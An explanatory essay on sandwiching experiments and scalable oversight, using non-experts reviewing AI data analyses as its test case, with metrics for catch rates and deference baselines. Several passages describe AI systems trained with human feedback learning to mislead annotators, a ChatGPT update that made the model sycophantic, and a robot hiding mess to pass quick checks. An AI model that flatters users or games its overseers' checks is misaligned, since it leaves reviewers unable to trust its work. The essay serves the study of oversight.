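# Data-analysis review as a test of whether non-experts can oversee more capable AI

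## What sandwiching experiments are, and why data analysis suits them

People with no training in statistics or programming now upload spreadsheets to AI assistants and get back totals, charts and recommendations. A reviewer then has to decide whether to believe the result. A non-expert reviewer is one who could not have done the analysis alone. Researchers have a practical reason to study these reviewers, since businesses act on the numbers. A more general reason is that everyone may one day be in roughly the same position, checking work by AI that is more capable than they are. Data analysis suits this research because researchers can often find out afterwards whether the reviewer was right.

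In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024) describe an invented case in which a review goes wrong. A company that sells on an e-commerce platform wants to know how many distinct products bought in November were returned. Its table has one row per order, with the date, product code, number of units and order status. Alex, an analyst, uploads the table and asks an AI assistant how many of the items purchased in November were returned to the seller. The assistant writes and runs code, explains its steps in plain English and answers 5. Alex reads the explanation, skims the code without fully understanding it and accepts the answer. The correct answer is 2, but the assistant had added up units instead of counting distinct products. Alex finds the error only because two colleagues did the same analysis themselves, one in a spreadsheet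 and one in Python.

This kind of mistake is a silent error, in which the analysis runs without any failure message and gives a plausible result, in this case 5 returns. The mistake arose partly because "items" in Alex's request can mean units or products. The assistant's count was a fair reading of his words, but not the one he intended.

### Feedback from people who cannot judge the work

If an error gets past Alex, the 5 goes into a report and somebody acts on it. The error also does harm in training, because developers shape chat models partly with human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of outputs, and a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which output they will prefer. The developer then optimises the chat model against those predictions. The method grew out of the observation that people can often recognise a good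 output even when nobody can write a formula for one. As *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) points out, RLHF assumes that pooled human judgements make a valid training signal, and most of the major RLHF papers do not report how far their annotators agreed with one another.

Suppose Alex is the annotator. He has no reason to prefer a hesitant 2 to a clear and confident 5, and if he picks the 5, training rewards it. Over many thousands of comparisons, the developer may train a model that is good at producing analyses that look right to people like Alex.

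Researchers disagree about how strongly this happens in practice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reported that after RLHF, human approval of the model's answers rose by between 6.0% and 14.3%, depending on the task and the reward model, while correctness barely changed. But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the code. For the reading-comprehension task, the training code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model was not given the story at all. When they fixed this in one setting and used a newer base model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the misleading behaviour disappeared. They re-ran only that setting, without human evaluators, so they have not refuted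 the original result in general, but its numbers are still weak evidence for the size of the effect.

The critics do not dispute the incentive, and they add that it has caused trouble in production systems optimised for user feedback. OpenAI described one such case in May 2025. An update to ChatGPT that April had made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. One of the changes in the update was an extra reward signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial individually but may have caused the sycophancy in combination. The company added, in a sentence quoted by Willison (2025), that together they had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal. A thumbs-up on a data analysis is also a weak signal because it shows that the user liked the answer, as Alex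 liked the 5, not that it was correct.

### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight covers methods for reliably supervising AI systems on work that people could not do or judge unaided. The term goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), where the problem was that people had too little time to check an AI's work. Its example is a robot that cleans an office. Ideally, the robot would try to satisfy a user who spent a few hours inspecting the result in detail. Nobody has time to do this for every training example, so the developer relies on quicker checks, such as whether the user seems happy on seeing the office or whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot can do well on both by hiding the mess under the rug. The paper discusses ways to get more out of a small number of careful inspections, for instance by learning which quick checks predict their results and when those checks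 stop being reliable.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, treat the shortage as one of skill. They define scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. The difference matters for data analysis. In the 2016 version, a careful verdict is available but takes time. An analyst with a free afternoon would probably have caught the 5, whereas a shop manager who cannot read the code might spend the same afternoon on it and understand it no better.

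Much of the research treats oversight as a source of training signals. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that at deployment, the overseer is often a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. Reviewers of data analyses routinely make this kind of decision. Doing it well would be valuable even if no model were trained on the verdicts, though a developer could also use them to improve training.

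There is little evidence from real-world use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production, and reports no known literature on extending *human* oversight to large volumes of AI output such as code and experiments. An oversight protocol is a fixed procedure or aid meant to make a reviewer's judgement more reliable, such as a checklist or a debate between two models with the reviewer as judge. Meanwhile, developers have moved partway toward letting AI do the overseeing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, warns that human operators may then struggle to understand and verify the oversight system itself.

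### The sandwiching design

An oversight protocol is hard to test on a model that is more capable than everyone, because nobody can grade the supervisors' work. Cotra proposed a way around this in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues turned it into a formal design in 2022. In a sandwiching experiment, researchers choose a task at which the model is better than typical people but worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model, and experts score the results.

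The non-expert participants understand the task and want it done well, but they lack some skill or knowledge they need to do it reliably or to supervise a model that does it. The model has most or all of the necessary skill but does not reliably apply it when simply asked. The expert evaluators have everything they need to judge the work, and their supervision represents the best that anyone could provide.

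Bowman and colleagues define "misaligned" narrowly in this setting. A model is capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as adding a few good examples to the prompt, gets it to perform well. It is misaligned if it is capable in that sense but performs poorly when asked without such help. The assistant in the November case seems to fit this definition, since it could almost certainly have counted distinct products if Alex had explicitly asked it to.

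The work runs in two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts try repeatedly to get the model to perform reliably, and they stop when they are convinced they have succeeded. The experts look at the result only after that, and compare it with what the model achieves under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, researchers revise the protocol and run the inner loop again. They finish by judging whether any protocol of that type is good enough and, if none is, how often they fail and how much harm the failures would do.

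The non-experts may not consult the experts or read anything they have already written until an inner loop ends. In an example that Bowman and colleagues take from Cotra, people who are not clinicians try to get sound medical advice from a language model without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. The experiment would lose its purpose without this rule. Alex discovered his error by looking at his colleagues' work, and nobody will have that help once no colleague can do the job. Bowman and colleagues want techniques that let people complete the inner loop correctly on the first attempt, without expert input. Deciding when to stop is therefore part of the test. A group that accepts a bad result and stops too early has failed at oversight, even if the model could have done better.

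In their first trial, people working with a chatbot outscored both the chatbot alone and their own unaided efforts. The trial loosened the design in two ways. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it or inspect its insides, and an existing answer key replaced live experts. Both changes suit data analysis rather well, since a business user cannot retrain the assistant either. But without live experts, researchers can only estimate the upper slice of the sandwich, which is how well an expert could have done with the same model.

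*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) adapts the design for users with little software expertise. In this version, the non-expert cannot fully specify the result they want, let alone verify it. This describes Alex well, whose trouble began with the word "items". The expert does not help produce the work and only rates how well the final document matches the user's intention.

### What data analysis offers, and where it is awkward

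Data analysis is useful for these experiments mostly because many of its answers can be checked. Alex's colleagues used different tools and both got 2, which is about as firm a ground truth as an experimenter could hope for. Ground truth is the answer, or the list of errors, that experts establish and researchers use to score a reviewer's verdict. The assistant also hands over code, comments, an explanation and outputs, so a researcher can rerun the code, open the intermediate tables and find the step where the count went wrong, or insert an error on purpose and see who notices.

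Rerunning the code is a limited check, since Alex could do it a hundred times and get 5 every time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes a human verifier by two rates that help explain this limit: how often a check lets a false claim through, and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Almost anybody can rerun code correctly, but doing so lets through every misreading of the question. Listing the product codes in the returned rows would have shown at once that 5 was wrong, though a person who has never filtered a table may well get the list wrong. A protocol for non-experts needs checks that keep both rates tolerably low, which are harder to find than checks that keep only one low.

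Data analysis also has many real non-experts who could take part in a study. For one of their tasks, Bowman and colleagues had to limit participants' knowledge artificially, by giving them five minutes with a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Gu and colleagues note that requests in plain language make analysis tools accessible to people who are not expert programmers, and that conclusions from data feed into high-impact decisions in science, business and government. A study can therefore recruit people who already face this oversight problem at work.

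Scoring is less clean than it looks, though, partly because questions are ambiguous. Gu and colleagues argue that natural language is flexible enough to make misreadings unavoidable, so errors are likely to persist whichever model is used. That may be too strong, since a better assistant could ask Alex which meaning he intended or report both counts. But somebody still has to know which count the business needs, and researchers have to choose one reading as the study's ground truth. If the wording allows both readings, a reviewer who accepts the 5 may lose a mark just for interpreting a noun differently from the researchers.

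Two analysts can use different methods without either being wrong. Suppose the company asks whether returns rose this year. One analyst might divide returns by orders and leave out the week of a courier strike, while another divides by units sold and keeps that week in. A good analyst would try several methods to see whether the conclusion holds. An expert who scores a reviewer's objections then has to separate errors from choices she would have made differently, and a second expert may disagree about which are which.

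Omissions, where the assistant leaves out a needed step, variable or check, pose another problem. Suppose the order table contains duplicate rows and the assistant never removes them. Every line of its code may be correct, so a reviewer who checks the code line by line may find nothing wrong. To notice the missing step, the reviewer has to know already that it is needed, and a non-expert tends to lack that knowledge. Omissions also make things harder for the researchers, who must decide which of the many steps an analyst could have taken were necessary.

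### Single-answer queries and open-ended analyses

How much these difficulties matter depends on what the user asked for. In a single-answer query, such as how many distinct products were returned, the data and the user's intention together determine one correct result, so a review can be scored by comparing its verdict with the answer key. In an open-ended analysis, the user wants an explanation or a recommendation (why are returns up, and should the company change its packaging?), and the analyst has to choose the measures, the comparison and the method. Gu and colleagues describe data analysis as more exploratory and iterative than software engineering, and its deliverable as the outcome of the analysis, not the code. For such work, the ground truth is at best a list of errors that experts agree on, and a reviewer may raise a sound objection that isn't on the list.

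Studying only queries is convenient and suits some purposes, but it is a rather weak test of oversight. Bowman and colleagues describe the unambiguous multiple-choice questions in their own trial as a controlled and relatively unrealistic setting, and note that because such questions are common on the web, the model had to some extent trained for them. The researchers expect oversight to matter most where a model does something substantially different from what it was trained to do. By the same reasoning, a study built on precisely worded counting questions can show whether reviewers catch a wrong filter, but little about whether they would see through a bad argument that packaging drives returns. Open-ended studies are closer to the work that people will most need to oversee, but experts may disagree about the answer key.

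It also isn't always clear from a request which kind it is. Alex's question looked like a single-answer query, but it became one only after somebody decided that an item meant a product.

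## What a review study must measure to say anything about oversight

Researchers who show AI analyses to people can record whether those people trusted the result, how long they took or which errors they noticed. Only some of this bears on oversight. The sandwiching design implies five conditions for a study that does:

1. Researchers measure the skill of the reviewers, the model and the experts on the same tasks, and the model comes out in the middle.
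2. The experts stay out until scoring.
3. Researchers compare the oversight protocol with a baseline.
4. The outcome is the correctness of whatever the reviewers accept or produce.
5. The model has the ability to do the task but does not reliably use it.

A study can miss one or two of these conditions and still be worth reading. The conditions mainly help readers work out which conclusions a result can support.

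### Skill, and who has it

Job titles are a poor guide to skill, so researchers have to test it. Bowman and colleagues hired five people for each of their two tasks, then dropped one from each group. One task used exam questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice tests for students and professionals. The person dropped from that task scored 84% without help, while the other four averaged 57%. On the other task, which used stories and a five-minute limit, the corresponding scores were 89% and 49%. Both people beat the model's best result, so they didn't count as non-experts under the study's design. But the researchers acknowledge that excluding people after seeing their scores makes it harder to observe cases in which the model's help does no good. A qualifying test with different questions before the experiment would avoid most of this problem.

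In data analysis, the ranking may also depend on what the reviewer has to do. A shop manager may be better than any colleague at noticing that a returns figure is implausible for November, but unable to write the query that would check it. A study should therefore measure both how well its reviewers do an analysis alone and how well they judge one.

Experts' knowledge can reach participants even when no expert takes part in the review. Bowman and colleagues showed participants the correct answer after every question. Participants seem to have learned little about the subject matter from this, since accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work. But they could see which of their tactics were working, and real overseers don't get that feedback. In a data-analysis study, this kind of help may be harder to notice. If researchers write a checklist after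 the experts have found the errors, or highlight the step that contains the mistake, the reviewers are partly relying on the experts' answers. Telling reviewers that a third of the analyses are wrong also helps them.

The condition on ability matters because a reviewer can do little except reject the work of a model that can't do the job. Researchers can check for unused ability by trying better ways to get answers from the same model. In the MMLU trial, the model scored 57.2% when simply asked the questions. Putting five solved questions in the prompt raised this to 61.9%, and sampling 20 attempts at step-by-step reasoning and keeping the best-rated one raised it to 65.6%. Bowman and colleagues considered these gains rather weak evidence of unused ability. They relied more on the 75.4% scored by people working with the model, though that figure has another possible explanation.

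### Catch rates, false alarms and the deference baseline

A study that measures only reviewers' confidence, trust or satisfaction can't show whether the oversight worked. Confidence is easy to measure, but it can mislead. Access to the model raised average confidence on the exam questions from 54% to 80%. Accuracy also rose, but when the participants' combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

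A study needs two numbers to score reviewers' verdicts for correctness. The catch rate is the share of wrong analyses, or of known errors, that reviewers flag. The false alarm rate is the share of correct analyses that they flag as wrong. Neither is enough alone, since a reviewer who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%. If the two rates are equal, the reviewer's flags carry no information about which analyses are wrong, even if the catch rate is high.

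Researchers then need to compare the accuracy of the verdicts with the deference baseline, which is the accuracy of accepting every analysis the model produces. If 30% of analyses are wrong, deference is right 70% of the time and takes no effort. The table shows two invented cases, each with 1,000 analyses and a false alarm rate of 10%. In the right-hand column, a better model makes fewer errors, but they are harder to spot.

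| | 30% wrong, catch rate 50% | 5% wrong, catch rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong analyses flagged | 150 | 10 |
| Wrong analyses accepted | 150 | 40 |
| Correct analyses accepted | 630 | 855 |
| Correct analyses flagged | 70 | 95 |
| Accuracy of verdicts | 78% | 86.5% |
| Deference baseline | 70% | 95% |
| Share of accepted analyses that are wrong | 19.2% | 4.5% |

Reviewers became much worse at finding errors even though their accuracy rose from 78% to 86.5%, a rise that came entirely from the model's better analyses. Reviewers in the left-hand column were eight points more accurate than if they had accepted every analysis, while those in the right-hand column were 8.5 points less accurate. Review in the right-hand column also barely reduced the error rate among accepted analyses, which was 4.5%, compared with 5% without review.

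Let *p* be the share of analyses that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate. Reviewers' verdicts are then accurate at a rate of *pc* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*), while deference, which accepts every analysis, is accurate at a rate of 1 − *p*. The difference is *pc* − (1 − *p*)*f*, so review beats deference only if *c*/*f* is larger than (1 − *p*)/*p*. The catch rate must be more than 2.3 times the false alarm rate when 30% of analyses are wrong, and more than 19 times when 5% are. Reviewers who kept their 50% catch rate when the better model arrived would still be accurate only 88% of the time, compared with 95% for deference. Accuracy figures are therefore not comparable between studies with different error rates, and they are nearly impossible to interpret when the error rate is not reported.

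### When review pays although deference scores higher

Accuracy gives a false alarm and a missed error the same weight, though they are seldom equally bad. If Alex flags a correct count, a colleague loses some time rechecking it, but if he accepts a wrong one, the company may reorder stock that customers keep sending back.

Suppose a review takes five minutes and every flagged analysis goes to an expert, who needs an hour to check and repair it. In the case where 5% of analyses are wrong, 1,000 reviews take 83 hours and the 105 flagged analyses take another 105. This work stops ten errors, at about 19 hours per error. That much time is worth spending on a table of drug doses but not on an internal note about November returns. In the case where 30% are wrong, the same process takes two hours per error stopped.

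If the expert ignored the reviewers and spent all 188 hours checking randomly chosen analyses, she would find about nine errors, nearly as many as she and the reviewers found together. So this kind of review is worthwhile mainly when expert hours are much scarcer than reviewer hours, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant for. But once no expert can recheck a flagged analysis, somebody can only discard it or ask the model again, and a false alarm means losing a correct result.

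For these reasons a study should report both rates and the share of wrong analyses. Readers can then put in their own costs.

### How much of the gap a protocol closes

Researchers often want one number for how far a protocol brings reviewers towards expert performance. The gap recovered, *G*, is the share of the distance between a baseline and expert accuracy that the protocol closes:

*G* = (assisted − baseline) / (expert − baseline)

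When 30% of the analyses are wrong, reviewers who always defer to the AI score 70%. If experts would score 95% and reviewers score 78%, the reviewers have closed 8 of the 25 points between the deference baseline and expert performance, so *G* is 0.32. A value of 1 means that reviewers match the experts, and a negative value means that they would have scored higher by always deferring.

*G* is convenient, but it is sensitive to the choice of baseline and to the estimate of expert accuracy. In the MMLU trial, people with the model scored 75.4%, and the estimate for experts was 90%. They closed 0.55 of the gap to the experts when measured from their unaided score of 57.2%, but 0.40 when measured from the model's best solo result of 65.6%. The expert figure is a guess at how a committee of specialists would do, and if the true figure were 85%, the 0.40 would become 0.51. *G* can also take extreme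 values when the model is nearly as accurate as the experts. In the case with 5% wrong, where deference scores 95%, *G* would be −4.25 if experts scored 97%, because the gap would be only two points.

The choice of baseline can change whether an oversight protocol appears to help or hurt. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, argue that oversight protocols should have to beat simply deferring to the model. In a preliminary experiment, they gave 192 people difficult questions with two possible answers, on law, surgery and translation from the constructed language Lojban. People who could chat with a model were right 69% of the time, and others who could also read the model's arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time. The model alone scored 75%. If expert accuracy is taken as 100%, the arguments recovered 0.13 of the gap between the chat-only group and experts,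 but −0.08 of the gap between deference and experts. The difference between 73% and 75% was not statistically significant, but it isn't evidence that the people added anything.

Recchia and colleagues also went back to the transcripts of the MMLU trial. They suspected that participants answered a question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. Conversations that ended in a correct answer averaged 4.5 turns, compared with 5.6 for the others, and participants did best on questions where they had not consulted the model. This evidence is only suggestive, because hard questions would lead to both long conversations and wrong answers.

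A rough calculation shows how much the strategy could explain. If participants know some answers and guess blindly among the four options on the rest, an unaided score of 57.2% means that they know about 43% of the answers. If they accepted the model's answer on the other 57% of questions, and it was right 57.2% of the time there too, they would score 75.6%, close to the actual 75.4%. The match is partly luck, since people have partial knowledge and the model probably struggles with some of the same questions. On the timed stories, where participants had little chance of already knowing the answer, the same calculation gives 72%, about five points below the observed 76.8%. Participants may have done more than defer to the model there, such as asking it for quotations and looking them up.

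The strategy improves on deferring to the model, but the gain shrinks as the model gets better. If people know a share *k* of the answers and the model is right at a rate *m*, they beat deference by *k*(1 − *m*), which is zero on questions they can't answer themselves. The strategy also weakens the argument that the team's score reveals unused ability in the model, because some of the gain may have come from what the participants already knew. A data-analysis study can guard against this by reporting results separately for the tasks reviewers could have solved alone.

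### Planted and natural errors

Researchers can show reviewers natural errors, which the model made by itself, or errors they planted. If they plant the errors, they know where each mistake is, can include as many omissions as wrong filters, and can make half of the analyses wrong. With natural errors at a rate of 5%, they would need 2,000 reviews to observe 100 wrong analyses, whereas at 50% they need 200.

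Some oversight experiments make a similar choice when they use a model as a consultant, assigning it to argue for the wrong answer half of the time. This gives researchers equal amounts of data on right and wrong advice, and a judge who always defers scores only 50%. But Recchia and colleagues point out that this design leaves out a realistic source of bias, the judge's knowledge that the model is usually right. They prefer open consultancy, in which the model argues for whichever answer it has chosen. They knew of no published test in which an oversight protocol had beaten this demanding baseline with human judges and a frontier model as consultant. Their own main study used the model's natural answers, of which 12 of 48 were wrong.

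Planted errors in data analyses have a similar drawback, because reviewers who find a mistake in every second analysis will probably look harder than those who find one in twenty. A planted error can also be too easy to spot. If a researcher changes a line of code so that it counts units but leaves a comment about distinct products, an attentive reader can notice the contradiction without understanding the calculation. But when the assistant itself misread Alex's question, its code, explanation and answer could all contain the same mistake.

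Natural errors only show how reviewers handle the unintentional mistakes that models make today. Researchers worried about models that deliberately mislead users have good reason to plant persuasive errors. Bowman and colleagues similarly note that in debate, where one side has to argue for a wrong answer, even a normally helpful model produces skilled, misleading arguments, which makes the test harder and more realistic. A reasonable compromise for data analysis is to collect natural errors and show them more often than they occur. Researchers can then use the catch rate and false alarm rate to estimate how well reviewers would do at other error rates, provided that reviewers don't become much less vigilant when errors are rare.

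### Where the answer key comes from and how it fails

All these measures depend on an answer key, and keys contain mistakes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 analyses are wrong, and another 20 are correct but marked wrong in the key. A flawless reviewer would flag the 50 and accept the 20, but the researchers would record a catch rate of 50 out of 70, or 71%. As models improve, mistakes in the key make up a larger share of their apparent errors. Researchers have found wrong expert answers even in SPIDER, a well-known collection of database questions.

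Making a better answer key takes a lot of work. *DataSpace* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 410 tasks in which an AI agent receives a question and a folder of files, typically 20, and has to return a complete table. The folders mix spreadsheets, databases, long reports and sometimes video. The team started with two existing collections of questions about clinical and financial databases, each question paired with a query that computes the answer. They translated questions and data between English and Chinese, sampled the data and spread the samples across the files. They then ran each query on the new data to get a provisional answer. This showed that the query worked, but not that it matched the question, and a mismatch of that kind made Alex's count wrong.

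Eleven experts then reviewed the tasks, at least two per task. They first solved the task seeing only the question and the files. They had to cite the row, page or moment of video that supported their answer and write down how they had interpreted the question, including how they treated duplicates. They saw the provisional answer only after submitting this work. Each expert then judged that answer and separately wrote the scoring rules, such as how many decimals to compare and whether the order of rows matters. A task passed if the experts accepted the answer and had written identical rules. If not, they argued from evidence in the files instead of voting, a repairer changed as little as possible, and the same experts checked the new version. The team removed tasks that the experts could not settle.

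This procedure would probably have exposed the ambiguity in "items", but the experts would then have had the question reworded. The answer key is reliable partly because the benchmark excludes ambiguous questions like Alex's, so few reviewers in a study that borrows the key will struggle with ambiguous requests. Blind solving also can't rule out a mistake that both experts make, and any agreement they reach after discussing a task is not independent.

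Longer analyses are harder to score. *DSAEval* (2026), a benchmark of real-world data science problems, gives agents a series of tasks on one dataset in which earlier results affect later decisions. A bad cleaning step at the start could make every later number wrong, and researchers would have to decide whether a reviewer who flags only the last number has caught the error. *DAComp* includes open-ended business problems and uses a language model to grade answers to them against detailed rubrics. The paper reports validating this judge experimentally, but in an oversight study the judge would stand in for the experts, and it might overlook the same things as the model whose work the reviewers are checking.

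### Whether models still fall in the middle

A sandwiching study only works while experts can do better than the model. Li and colleagues tested six models released between April and July 2026, all with the same simple agent software. Grok 4.5 solved 66.3% of the tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol 64.6% and Kimi K3 53.4%, while the other three scored below 40%. Of the 410 tasks, 334 were solved by at least one model and 76 by none.

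Experts agreed on an answer to every task, so there seems to be room to improve on the best model, though how much is unclear. The right comparison would be with the accuracy of the experts' blind first attempts, which the review system stored, but Li and colleagues report no accuracy for experts or non-experts. A person who can't write a query would presumably solve few of these tasks without help, but a review study would have to measure that baseline.

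The score of 66% also understates what the best model, Grok 4.5, can do. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a cause for each of 136 failures by Grok 4.5, and a person checked each proposal. In 60 of them, the agent had found the correct result but submitted it with extra or missing columns. Counting all 60 as correct would raise the score to 81%, though that is too generous, since some of the tables may have lacked a column that the user had asked for. Only five failures came from faulty computation. This is fairly good evidence that the model has the ability but does not reliably use it. Results for another model, MiMo-V2.5, support this reading, since its score varied between 31% and 46% when only the agent software around it changed.

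Researchers should rescore these outputs before showing them to reviewers. An unrequested extra column counts as a failure in the benchmark, but a manager could reasonably accept the table, and the study would then record that she missed an error that did her no harm. The 31 failures in which the agent misunderstood the request would make better test material. A non-expert who can't check a query may still know what she meant to ask, so she has some chance of catching these errors. Knowing this isn't always enough, since Alex knew what he meant and still accepted the 5.

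## Surveys of business users reading AI analyses

In two small surveys published in August 2025, Virk and Liu tested whether business knowledge helps people who can't read code to spot bad analyses. In the first, ten marketing and sales professionals with no programming experience judged eight analyses of marketing data by Llama-3.1-70B, which Meta had released the year before. The participants read a plain-language account of what the model's code did, but saw neither the code nor the data. Virk and Liu told them repeatedly that the AI often makes mistakes, asked them to identify the mistakes and offered a bonus for doing so.

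Together, the participants found a variety of real flaws, but they detected no single flaw consistently. All ten missed some flaws that Virk and Liu considered safety-critical, meaning serious enough to compromise a business decision.

In one case, the model tested a single price when it should have tested a range. It also ignored holidays and lagged effects, such as when people see an advert one week and act on it the next. According to Virk and Liu, recognising many of the flaws took only knowledge of the field, or no special knowledge at all. The single price seems to be one of the easiest to spot, since a reader needs neither statistics nor marketing experience to ask what would happen at other prices. Noticing the missing holidays takes some familiarity with sales figures. Lagged effects are harder, because a reviewer has to know that adverts can work slowly and realise from the description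 that the model assumed they don't.

Virk and Liu give the shares of three categories of flaw as 72.2%, 33.3% and 40.7%. The paper links these percentages to 79 flaws, but no whole number out of 79 gives 33.3% or 40.7%. They do match 39, 18 and 22 out of 54. Those three counts add up to 79, so the most likely explanation is that there were 54 flaws and some belonged to more than one category. If there were 79 flaws with one category each, the shares would be 49%, 23% and 28%. The categories rank in the same order either way, but the largest covers nearly three quarters of the flaws in the first case and about half in the second.

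### Whether people failed to use what they knew

Virk and Liu think the underlying problem is that people struggle to apply their expertise, or ordinary critical thinking, in an unfamiliar technical setting. For example, a sales manager who would always consider Christmas when comparing December sales with February sales may not think of it when reading about a statistical model.

This is plausible, but it assumes that the participants had the relevant knowledge. A direct test would first ask each person what could distort a comparison of weekly sales, and only later show them an analysis that ignores holidays. Someone who names holidays in the first task but doesn't notice the omission in the second has failed to apply what they know, while someone who misses holidays both times may not know that they matter. Without the first task, researchers can't distinguish these two cases.

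Virk and Liu reject overconfidence as an explanation, because they had warned the participants and had prompted and paid them to look for mistakes. That makes blanket trust in AI unlikely, but a person can accept that AI often errs and still find the analysis in front of her convincing. Some participants' survey answers suggested that they were not interested in how the model had solved the problem and preferred visual summaries of what to do. A reviewer who skims the method out of lack of interest will miss flaws that she would have understood.

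The task may have made the participants look worse than they are. They had to list mistakes, but a manager usually only has to decide whether to rely on an analysis, and one serious flaw is enough to reject it. Suppose an analysis has five flaws, and a reviewer has an independent 20% chance of noticing each one. Then 80% of reviewers will miss any given flaw, but 67% will notice at least one. Reviewers can therefore miss most individual flaws and still judge fairly well whether to rely on an analysis.

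Open-ended lists also depend heavily on what people think they should report. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, cite an audit of AI-written medical notes in which the share of notes with something to report ranged from 27.8% to 96.5%, depending on the review instructions. AI models did that reviewing, so people may respond less strongly to instructions. But *One note in three* (2026), which describes the audit, says that the mix of errors in a published study also partly reflects what its human reviewers were looking for. A marketing professional who understood "mistakes" to mean wrong statements might have doubted the single price and not written that down.

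The missing data and code are another possible explanation. In *Vibe Analysis* (2026), 18 data visualisation practitioners described how they check AI analyses. Eight looked for visible errors, five spot-checked a few data points, five looked at descriptive statistics such as the minimum and maximum, four ran the code and three went back to the raw data. Virk and Liu's participants could do little of this. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999), 60 information systems students inspected a spreadsheet with eight planted errors and, working alone, caught 63% of the errors. The tasks and the people differ too much for a direct comparison, but reviewers can evidently find a fair number of errors when they can inspect the work itself.

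Code alone would probably have helped these participants very little. Zi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, found that even beginning programmers succeeded in only 32.5% of tasks that required them to understand AI-written code. Showing participants the data seems more promising, since a table with a jump in sales every December might well have reminded somebody of holidays. The table might also have been a better guide than prose. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports that AI-written explanations made people rely more on the AI's answers and impaired their detection of wrong ones, while passages from the source documents struck a better balance. But the lack of data can't explain why half of the participants missed the single price, because that flaw was visible in the description and finding it took no calculation.

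All of these results come from ten people. If a quarter of all marketing professionals would catch a certain flaw, everyone in a random group of ten would still miss it about 6% of the time. With 54 such flaws, the whole group would miss about three. A flaw that all ten missed is probably hard to notice, but a fair minority of the profession might still catch it. Five of the ten caught the single-price flaw, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

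### Omissions

All three examples are omissions, since the model left out the other prices, the holidays and the lags. The single price is the mildest, because the description mentions the price the model tested and a reader can question it, whereas an analysis that ignores holidays may never mention them.

A shop owner can ask whether an AI's data analysis accounts for Christmas without rebuilding the model, but she has to think of the question herself because the text won't prompt it. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on legal documents drafted by AI, makes a claim that is too strong for data analysis. It argues that a reviewer can find an omission only by redoing the work, because nothing in an output points to what is absent.

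Psychologists have long known that people give too little weight to what is missing from the information in front of them. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) gave people diagrams that sorted the possible reasons a car won't start, and some of the diagrams were missing whole branches. Anyone who noticed a gap should have attributed more of the failures to "all other problems", but the researchers reported in *Fault Trees* that participants were "quite insensitive" to the missing branches. Consumer research has found something similar, and *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* notes that cueing people to the gap helps.

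None of this shows that omissions are harder for reviewers to find than other errors. The Society of Actuaries (2008) lists omissions among the spreadsheet errors that people are least likely to find, but it also lists errors of logic, which are visible in the spreadsheet. The best direct comparison comes from medicine. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes how Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians to deal with 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal with them adequately, and that physicians sent 35–45% of the erroneous drafts unedited.

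According to Fox and colleagues, the physicians caught roughly a quarter to a third of both omissions and objective errors. The study used only four flawed drafts, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two rates. Still, the result is evidence against people being especially bad at noticing omissions. AI critics did show a large gap in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), where they caught 71–86% of planted additions to an answer key but only 10–15% of planted omissions. The physicians were experts in the subject matter, so ignorance alone can't explain their low catch rates.

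People do better in some other studies that Fox and colleagues collected. Clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions, which Fox and colleagues treat as an optimistic upper bound. Twelve radiologists found an average of 61.8%, but these omissions were missing words that a reader could detect from the report itself. A reviewer can check an output against a source document, but a data analysis usually has no equivalent. The closest substitute would be a list of what the analysis ought to contain, which a non-expert can't easily write. Omissions are therefore a serious weakness of human review, but on present evidence people miss them about as often as they miss other errors that take thought to find.

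### Separated steps and listed alternatives

The second survey tested whether a different presentation would help. Virk and Liu rewrote the AI's responses as clearly separated steps. Nine of the 18 participants saw only the steps, and the other nine also saw alternative approaches to each decision. The alternatives were a kind of cue, since they showed readers that the model could have done something else.

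Eight of the nine participants who saw only the steps found the single-price flaw, compared with five of ten in the first survey. Only four of nine found it when the alternatives were also shown. Separating the steps may help people notice a bad decision by putting it on its own line instead of inside a paragraph. The alternatives may then have drawn attention away from it. Virk and Liu say the alternatives were often too technical for the participants to evaluate.

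But the samples are too small to settle either point. If the presentation made no difference, chance would produce a gap as large as eight of nine against five of ten about one time in seven, and a gap as large as eight of nine against four of nine about as often. The five of ten also come from a separate survey, so the respondents may have differed as well as the format.

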